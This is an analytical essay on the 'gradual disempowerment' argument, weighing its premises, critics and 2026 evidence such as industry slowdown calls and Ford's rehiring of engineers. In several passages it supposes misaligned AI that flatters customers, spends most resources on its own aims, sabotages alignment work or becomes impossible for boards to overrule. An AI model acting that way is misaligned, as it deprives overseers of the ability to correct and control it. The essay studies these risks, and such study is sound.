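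The argument appeared in January 2025. A conference version, *Position*, followed later that year, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026. The paper relies on economics, history and analogy and contains no experiments. There is much more data for some of its premises than for others.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
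| Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today | Long records of rising incomes and longer lives, with terrible exceptions |
| They do so partly because they depend on people, not only because people vote and shop | Good data on how much they depend on people, but disputed history on whether that is why they serve them |
| Competition rewards whoever replaces people with AI | Early examples from business, some of which firms reversed |
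| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | Mainly an analogy with states that live on oil |
| Losses in one domain speed up losses in others | Historical examples, but no measure of the overall effect |
| The losses become permanent | Reasoning alone |

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human agency. Researchers would therefore have no agreed way to tell if it had already begun.

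### An economy that needs fewer workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for human labour has made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. Businesses sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, people would no longer have wages to spend on coffee. Even if the landlord's agent obeyed her perfectly, she would have trouble collecting rent if her tenants' employers had replaced them with agents.

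These figures measure how much the economy depends on people now. No modern economy has ever run without human labour, so they can't show what would happen if that dependence ended.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI might eventually do the harder ones too. Employers would then have strong reasons to switch, since software is cheap to copy, can run all night, and requires no payroll taxes or pensions. Expectations could speed this up. If students think AI will take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

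Wages may be a poor warning sign because, in a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. One possible reason is that AI makes everything else cheap, so the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck and pay well. Later, too few of those tasks are left for all the workers who want them. Ten years of rising wages would therefore be compatible with the argument, which makes it harder to test.

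Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or a state income but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The second outcome is much harder to believe, because people would first have to lose the savings, votes and legal rights they could use to protect themselves. Some researchers still take it seriously. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result, though this is his personal judgment and was not calculated from data.

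A milder version of this could come sooner. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams in which people defer heavily to AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, well before agents replace anyone.

### Culture without human carriers

The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, they have all needed human carriers, which limits the harm they can do. The Shakers, for example, a celibate Christian sect, have dwindled to a handful of members. A doctrine that AI systems could write, recommend and pass on to one another would not face this limit.

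The paper's example is a personality called Sydney, which emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was moody and sometimes hostile, and users posted so many of its conversations that it became news. Those posts then entered the training data for new models. Models from other companies could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it entertaining. It shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through the internet, but not that such patterns can spread without a human audience. The claim that they can is probably the most speculative part of the argument. People also disagree about what a healthy culture would be, so it's hard to say what would count as evidence of decline.

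Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the situation of many Indigenous artists in North America. These artists have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents did, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish and still have little effect on where society is heading.

### What oil states can tell us

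Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. On one account of European history, states extended schooling and political rights largely because of this need. Even dictators need soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. A government with an automated army would not have to rely on soldiers' willingness to follow orders, and AI surveillance might let it break up protests before they grew.

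The paper's best evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly.

Real cases give this some support. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services, but they have little political influence and cannot vote out the emir. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment, but it is not evidence for absolute disempowerment.

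Norway is a counterexample, because it became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. This is probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when companies found the oil. Countries that are democracies when AI arrives might keep their institutions too. However, Norway still taxes its citizens and depends on their work, and AI could remove both ties. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil causes autocracy and how much it only helps autocrats who are already in power. The comparison makes the premise plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a country with independent courts and regular elections.

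### How one loss could speed another

One reply is that the three domains can protect one another. For example, if people lose their wages to AI, voters can make the government tax AI companies and share out the money.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can weaken people's control as easily as protect it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to sway governments and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If most people live on payments from the state, that may solve an economic problem, but it leaves them more dependent on a government that needs them less and so has less reason to care what they think.

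The losses from this kind of feedback can stay limited. Suppose that losing one unit of influence in the economy causes a further loss of half a unit through politics and culture, which causes a loss of another quarter, and so on. The total comes to two units, twice the original loss. Losses grow without limit only if each unit lost causes the loss of at least one more. Nobody has measured how much further loss each unit causes, and people can reduce it by passing laws or changing their habits.

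In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asked why the three domains, which serve people fairly well at the start, wouldn't reinforce one another in staying that way. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that they could, but that they can also easily reinforce one another in serving people worse. He worried most that the culture might come to favor handing power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary business competition could push culture in that direction even if people kept their money.

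### Collapse, or a handover inside AI companies

Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms is also gradual, but it ends with society breaking down. In an imagined 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem seems survivable, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

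Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep running very well but no longer serve people. The two accounts therefore imply different warning signs and remedies. Frequent blackouts and market crashes would support Kasirzadeh's account, while a booming economy in which people make fewer decisions each year would fit gradual disempowerment. Backup power stations and independent newsrooms would make a collapse less likely, but they would do little to help people whose government no longer depends on them.

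Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from a global shock, and connections let countries help each other. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs testing, for example with computer simulations. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that both accounts also assume AI progress continues without interruption.

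A third account focuses on AI companies. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues that today's language models lack the fixed goal that was supposed to make AI protect itself and gather resources, since each user gives them a new one. But Estep argues that their developers already do these things for them. Companies guard their models against theft, raise money for more chips and train better versions. In this account, as companies delegate this work to AI, the habit of protecting and improving AI gradually passes from people to the systems.

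Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers have delegated coding quickly, but they still decide what to build and review the work. A count of how often AI decides what to train next, or how much computing power to buy, would be better evidence that control is shifting to AI.

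Compared with Kulveit and colleagues, Estep puts less weight on people becoming economically useless and more on developers handing over particular decisions. Their recommendations differ even more. Estep wants people to merge with AI, and suggests combining the major AI systems into one cooperative system to end the race between them. That might reduce conflict, but it would also leave people with no rival system to turn to if the combined one went wrong. Estep expects that a system without competitors would have no reason to expand at people's expense, but this is a guess, because nobody has observed such a system.

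### Everyone, or everyone except the owners?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are examples of two more familiar dangers, either misaligned AI or a small group of people ending up with most of the power. He thinks everyone could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

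The economic part of the objection is that even if people stop earning wages, some of them will still own shares, land and data centres. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to their owners. Even if they could earn wages, making more of them would be so cheap that competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them.

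Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that ownership is less secure than it sounds. It's hard to keep a fair share of an economy that is changing very fast. The paper cites an essay by Beren Millidge about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth but still fell behind entrepreneurs. Ownership also lasts only as long as the state enforces it. Davidson answered that ownership already depends on the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author, made a good counterargument in the same discussion: a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry.

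Duvenaud also observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they were missing some of the best chances to gain from AI. Another participant in the discussion noted that these investment restrictions exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people. They give well-connected people an advantage over everyone else, but don't obviously give AI an advantage over people.

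Davidson seems to be right on this point. The economic argument gives good reasons to expect most people to lose influence, but much weaker reasons to expect everyone to. The difference may not matter much to people outside the small group of owners, because they would be unable to correct the systems that ran their lives even if a few hundred shareholders still could.

### How well aligned would AI have to be?

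The disagreement about misalignment is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, and thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems. Kulveit agrees that the problem disappears if "aligned" means doing what all of humanity would want after careful thought, but only because the problem is then solved by definition. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even if AI were aligned only in the first, weaker sense.

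Krueger replies that today's systems are not fully aligned, so a scenario that depends on some misalignment is not far-fetched. He adds that safer systems may cost more or work less well, so competition could keep firms from using them even after researchers learn how to build them.

A lot then depends on whether safety measures set companies back once or slow their growth every year, because even a small permanent slowdown eventually shrinks their share of the total far more than a larger one-time loss. Imagine two equally large groups of companies. If one group pauses to make its AI safe, loses 10% of its size and then grows as fast as the other, its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If safety instead slows its growth permanently, to 18% a year against the other group's 20%, its share falls to 46% after ten years, 30% after fifty and 16% after a hundred.

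Davidson expects alignment to become easier because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on it. If those systems were already fairly trustworthy, each generation could make the next one safer. If they were untrustworthy enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the more familiar one, that AI seeks power. He therefore doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for the decades that gradual disempowerment might take.

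Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Owners have to use powerful systems to keep up, but these systems deliver only a little of what their owners want and spend more than 99% of the resources on their own aims. People come to believe that this is fine or that nobody can change it. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI that is misaligned but does not seek power, which he now regards as a distinct danger worth some attention.

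Krueger thinks powerful people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a century and their AI then does as it likes. Once some of them accept, the others have to compete with them. Leaders who want to cooperate may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

### Whom does an institution's AI serve?

Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives would lose power if their AI was aligned. A few dozen people would run the leading states and companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost power.

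Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work. The person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves them, and the institution's AI will probably follow its interests too. If a government's AI is loyal to the state in general, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If the AI is loyal to the president personally, a republic starts to become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

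80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, illustrates the first possibility with a hypothetical company whose board overrules its AI's strategy. The share price plunges because the AI's strategy was better. The directors learn not to overrule the AI, even though they still have the legal power to do so.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. The second question is strong. Civil servants who refuse a minister's illegal orders are loyal to something other than the minister, and most people are glad they are. A government could also try to build AI that follows the law, including the laws that let voters replace their leaders and parliaments change policy.

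Such a system would avoid both of Kulveit's possibilities, as long as elections could change what it did. It would be unsafe in a country whose laws already kept one party in power, because it would enforce those laws more reliably than any police force. Honest advisers also help only people who listen to them. One of the paper's defenders agreed that truthful AI might be enough to prevent disaster, but wondered why today's leaders so often choose bad advisers.

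Davidson expects people to keep control of culture because they will own the AI systems that make films and write posts, and because people who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, so fewer others will imitate them. Duvenaud asked why, if ownership is enough, people already produce clickbait. A company that owns a thousand AI writers may use them to get clicks even if its shareholders dislike the results as much as anyone. Kulveit added that culture shapes what customers want, so their spending is not an independent check on it. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, some run by people with very little money, that influence some of the richest people in the world.

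### Is handing over control always bad?

Davidson thinks the paper is too quick to treat delegation as a loss. He argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make much better decisions. He compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old making important choices, and thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (2026) compares AI to a button that pays $1 million each time someone presses it, but also either warms the planet slightly or has a 1% chance of destroying the world. With a 1% risk per press, the world has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses. One reader of the essay calls this a "human safety problem". On that view, keeping people in power would not solve the problem, because people are the ones pressing the button.

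Human control doesn't guarantee good results. But people can delegate decisions to AI without losing control, as long as they can still challenge those decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses this test.

Davidson's case for handing over control is therefore strongest when people can check the results and change their minds. It is weaker for a permanent transfer, because people couldn't reverse it if they had misjudged how well aligned the AI was.

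### What happened to kings

The two sides disagree most directly about one historical example, the British monarchy. Kulveit uses it to show that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. Today he decides neither what the taxes are nor how the money is spent. People might one day own AI companies in a similar way, without controlling them.

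Another participant in the discussion objected that this process often involved force. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The American colonies broke away after a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI seizing some countries by force while the rest surrendered, which is much more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

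Culture mattered too, since most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and some of them persuaded their rulers that ordinary people deserved more power. If AI produced most of what people read, it could argue for its own advancement in the same way. The objector doubted that this would work as well. Voltaire may have succeeded partly because he was right, but Louis XVI's court also put up with him because few writers on its own side were as witty. With AI, even a poorly funded group could produce writing about as engaging as anyone else's, so people who preferred to stay in charge would have plenty of good writing that supported their view.

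Another explanation is that the king's role changed. Medieval kings were useful to the nobles for settling their disputes, and depended on their support. Once kings had enough power to rule without that support, the old reason for having them disappeared.

The critics better explain how kings lost most of their power, but Kulveit's point holds for the last stage, when force was no longer necessary. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. The monarch can still legally refuse, but doing so would cause a crisis, so in practice the power is gone. An "off" switch could become unusable in the same way if hospitals, banks and power stations all depended on the system it controlled.

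The English landowners are a closer match for gradual disempowerment than the kings, because they lost influence without being overthrown. They kept their estates, and many stayed rich, while other people became much richer and more influential. But neither example shows power passing to something that wasn't trying to get it. Parliament wanted the king's powers and the factory owners wanted profits, and both were human. So although this history is good evidence that titles and property don't guarantee influence, it is weak evidence that people as a whole could lose influence to AI that doesn't seek power.

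### Did humanity ever have control?

One could object that people can't lose a kind of control they never had, since humanity has never decided anything as a single body. In a liberal democracy, even a clear majority can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. Wealth and political power were also very unequal long before AI, so this may just be an old danger with better technology.

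This is a fair criticism of anyone who talks as if humanity were now in control. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions are only roughly in line with what people want, and they acknowledge that societies have seized people's property, revoked their rights and committed genocide. They argue that institutions' dependence on people has limited how badly they treat them. Even very bad governments have usually needed most of their subjects alive and working. That limit has failed many times, most terribly for groups that a government decided it could do without, and those failures are also consistent with the argument.

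The objection also leaves out the difference between slow, unequal control and no control. A large majority that cares about something for long enough can often elect new leaders and change the law, even against powerful companies. For example, governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though businesses profited from them. A reasonable test for gradual disempowerment would be whether most of a country's citizens could get a particular data centre closed within a few years if they wanted to. In most democracies, they probably still could.

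## Would people notice and reverse the loss in time?

People have already noticed some of the danger, and companies and governments have reversed some of the steps toward it. But most documented reversals followed a visible failure, while the argument about gradual loss of control largely concerns AI that seems to be working well. The argument's last two premises are that correction eventually becomes infeasible and that people don't act before then. The events of 2026 count against the second premise more than many of the scenarios would suggest, but nobody has yet shown that people can act quickly enough.

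### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are one-sided. In both, one loss makes the next more likely, and society slides towards disaster without much opposition. He says they leave out feedback that could counteract the losses, such as job losses leading to protests and then to laws that protect jobs.

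History suggests people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People also act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the layoffs had another cause.

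Adoption will probably be uneven too. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's government controls both the technology and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths rather than the same gradual loss of control everywhere. He also thinks there could be a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives.

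This is a strong objection to the claim that people will lose control smoothly, but a much weaker one to the claim that they could lose it at all. The looms and threshing machines spread anyway. The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is. Suppose that competition each year puts another 6% of a country's important decisions beyond effective human checks. With no resistance, all of them are beyond such checks after about 17 years. If a backlash each year recovers a fifth of the decisions already lost, the share lost levels off at 30%. If it recovers only a twentieth, all the decisions still end up beyond human checks, but it takes about 35 years.

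Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to contain a revolution, so protest may work better while governments still need human soldiers and police. A country that adopts AI more slowly than others keeps people who can do the work without it, and gives other countries something to compare themselves with. But it may also lose business to faster adopters and then hurry to catch up.

Jedlička accepts much of this. He writes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often escaped the traps created by new technologies, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape this one. His critique suggests that disempowerment would be less smooth and less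 certain than the scenarios describe. It would refute them only if resistance were strong and early enough to prevent disempowerment, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Resistance in 2026

Some of the resistance came from inside the AI industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

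In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, citing security concerns (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence that correction was still feasible then, at least for leading models that one company sells and runs. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Public opposition is broad, but its street protests have been small. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has backing from groups that seldom campaign together, including teachers' and actors' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. On 20 October, activists in 50 US cities and college campuses joined a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners ranging from a nurses'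 union to the Women's March. But only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Schools have gone further than most employers in restricting AI. Education Week reported in September that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. If students comply, the bans may help preserve skills that people would need to take work back from AI agents, though they don't restrict the use of agents in banks or ministries.

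Congress has moved more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

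Institutions often adapt to dangerous technologies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki mention the safety standards and regulators developed for aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. But they add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the technology improves faster.

People are also organising against restrictions. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a week of competing statements in July. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting models that anyone can download. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that giving everyone powerful AI would protect people from a future run by a handful of companies and governments. Jedlička also predicts this kind of opposition to restrictions, and expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it.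 That bloc would presumably grow as more people worked for AI companies or with their products.

### Why it is hard to slow down together

The employees who signed the July statement wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that keeps going can take customers from a rival that slows down, and avoids losing its own to a rival that doesn't. Countries face the same problem. A company may therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

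An agreement that everyone could check would remove much of the problem, but it may be illegal for competitors to make one. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They cite the public replies to Amodei's essay among their evidence.

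The suit leaves companies two other ways to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object if each company decides by itself to put safety first, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. But a company that slows down alone faces the prisoner's dilemma, and regulation depends on the government. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible.

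Governments tend to neglect dangers that build up slowly, and *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this neglect could reinforce itself if AI helps to run the state. In this scenario, visible emergencies attract attention and money, so officials move analysts from prevention to emergency work, and experts on long-term risks leave because they never get to finish their work. Eventually the state has too few capable people to challenge what its AI systems recommend. Those systems may also keep applying the values that prevailed when officials set them up, even after the public's values have changed.

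In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions decline past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing some attention to neglected problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but, as in the example of the weak backlash, doesn't prevent it. Sahoo proposes stronger protections, such as prevention budgets that cannot be spent on emergencies, and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would be faster, accepting some waste to stay in practice.

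The sequence is plausible, but the numbers come from a simulation and are not a forecast for any real government. The argument also depends on institutions refusing to pay to rebuild lost expertise once that becomes expensive, and real organisations sometimes do pay. Short attention spans can also help people keep control, because a dramatic incident such as the attack on Hugging Face makes a hidden problem visible. A loss of control is hardest to notice and reverse when no such incident occurs.

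### How a step becomes hard to undo

A choice can become locked in without being the best one. People can escape from lock-in, but it sometimes takes a law or a war. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks. Once British companies had laid track and built trains to fit it, none of them wanted to pay to switch widths, and it took an act of Parliament in 1846 to settle their "gauge war". The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the war did much to establish a single standard.

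The most obvious cause of lock-in with AI agents is the loss of trained people. Suppose an insurance office has 100 people who can assess claims. It gives the work to agents and stops hiring. It dismisses no one, but each year 10% of the remaining trained staff retire or take other jobs. After seven years, about 48 are left (100 × 0.9⁷).

Now suppose the office wants to take the work back. Two experienced people need two years to train a newcomer, and they can teach only one at a time. Trained staff keep leaving at the same rate.

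| Years without hiring | Trained staff left | Years to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 4 |
| 7 | 48 | 6 |
| 14 | 23 | 12 |
| 21 | 11 | 18 |

The office could recover within months by hiring experienced people from other insurers. But if every insurer had stopped hiring at about the same time, experienced people would be growing scarce across the industry, and every insurer would face the delays in the table. The example also assumes that the remaining staff keep their skills after years of watching agents do the work, and the evidence on whether people lose skills this way is conflicting.

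Replacing an agent with a person also costs money, and the higher that cost, the worse the agent has to be before anyone replaces it. If a landlord would have to spend $30,000 to replace her agent, and its mistakes cost her $500 a month more than a person's would, the change would take five years to pay for itself. She might reasonably put up with the mistakes.

When an organisation depends on an AI agent, replacing the agent would also harm people during the changeover. A hospital might be able to afford new schedulers but have no way to run its operating theatres while they learned the job. Managers could then leave a faulty agent running because switching it off would hurt patients sooner. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation in this position may still have the legal right and physical means to stop the system, but it lacks a workable alternative.

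People can also lose the legal authority to take back control. A city might sign a ten-year contract that lets a supplier's agents run its benefits office, with heavy penalties for leaving early. A parliament might require banks to use automated fraud checks, so no single bank could return to human checks. Lawmakers can change such rules, but that takes longer than changing a setting, and everyone who profits from the arrangement has a reason to object.

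### How Ford brought back its experienced engineers

Ford is one of the better-documented cases of a company relying too heavily on AI and then changing course. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that Ford had mistakenly believed it could bring in AI and still produce a high-quality product. According to The Next Web's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026), experienced engineers had left before passing on what they knew, so the automated tools worked from poor information and missed design flaws.

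Over three years, Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers, whom colleagues called "gray beards". They trained junior staff, reprogrammed the AI tools and ran weekly meetings to look for possible failures before designs reached the factory. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some were former Ford employees and others came from its suppliers. Ford also promoted some existing employees, so the figure doesn't mean that 350 people got back jobs they had lost to AI.

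Several things made this possible. The failure was expensive and easy to measure, since recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. People with the right experience were still available, partly because suppliers had kept employing them. Ford also controlled its own tools and could have the veterans change them. Competition encouraged Ford to correct the failure, because buyers can choose a more reliable car.

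In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, up from tenth the year before. The veterans may deserve much of the credit, but Ford also added more than 100,000 automated tests and a new software quality team. It still led US carmakers in recalls, with 51 in the first half of the year. Ford's chief operating officer says recall costs lag behind improvements in quality, which is reasonable, since recalls often involve older cars. Ford also continues to use AI, with an inspection system in 33 plants that alerts a worker when it finds a fault.

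Other companies, including Klarna, have made similar reversals. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that they are common enough to be nicknamed the "AI boomerang", but that nobody knows how common, partly because companies don't like to advertise their mistakes. Hiring managers told one staffing firm that they had refilled such jobs because the work needed human oversight and other skills. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Neither figure measures how many layoffs employers have actually reversed.

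Bussewitz also writes that companies often have no written record of how their staff did the work, and that people who lost their jobs to AI may no longer trust the employer who wants them back. Both obstacles probably grow with time, as memories fade and former employees settle into other careers.

These cases count against the premise that people don't act in time, but only for AI that performs badly. Ford and Klarna changed course because they could see that the results were worse. They had little reason to take work back from systems that were doing it well, and firms are likely to become most dependent on those systems. If such a system later began to serve its users badly in ways that didn't show up in costs or complaints, the company might lack the warning and the staff that Ford had.

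### Temporary dependence or permanent loss?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it. The two can differ widely. For example, a hospital may have almost no control over its records during a computer failure, but it will probably recover within days. A landlord whose agent follows every instruction has plenty of influence today, but she might have little chance of regaining control if the agent stopped obeying and nobody else could manage her buildings.

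They also distinguish between stopping one machine and stopping the process it belongs to. A bank could switch off an agent that approved bad loans while other agents kept paying out the loans it had approved. They name six things that affect whether people can intervene. They offer no scale for measuring these, but an inspector could still look for signs of each.

| What intervention depends on | Sign of temporary dependence | Sign that the loss may become permanent |
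|---|---|---|
| Finding the source | Staff can list every agent and what it controls | Each search turns up agents that nobody knew about |
| Seeing what it does | Independent reviewers catch most planted errors | Only other AI systems can judge the work |
| Authority to act | Managers sometimes overrule the agents, and the decision stands | Managers have the right to overrule them but haven't dared to for years |
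| Isolating it | Stopping an agent stops the activity | Other agents carry on or restart it |
| Dependence | Essential services keep running, more slowly, during a test shutdown | Managers cancel the test because it would be too dangerous |
| A fallback | Trained people or an independent supplier can take over | The backup relies on the same model, or nobody remembers how to use it |

One sign in the right-hand column doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove it either. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic means of recovery remains, including help from outside. A single company could show all six signs and still recover by hiring from its competitors, as Ford hired from its suppliers. The signs would be much more worrying if they appeared in most companies and government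 offices at once.

An organisation could hold a yearly drill in which it switches off its agents and records how long people take to restore the essential work. The trend in recovery times may be more informative than any single inspection. If a bank needed two days to restore payments in its first drill and two weeks in its fifth, it would have good reason to start training people again, even if its agents had never made a serious mistake.
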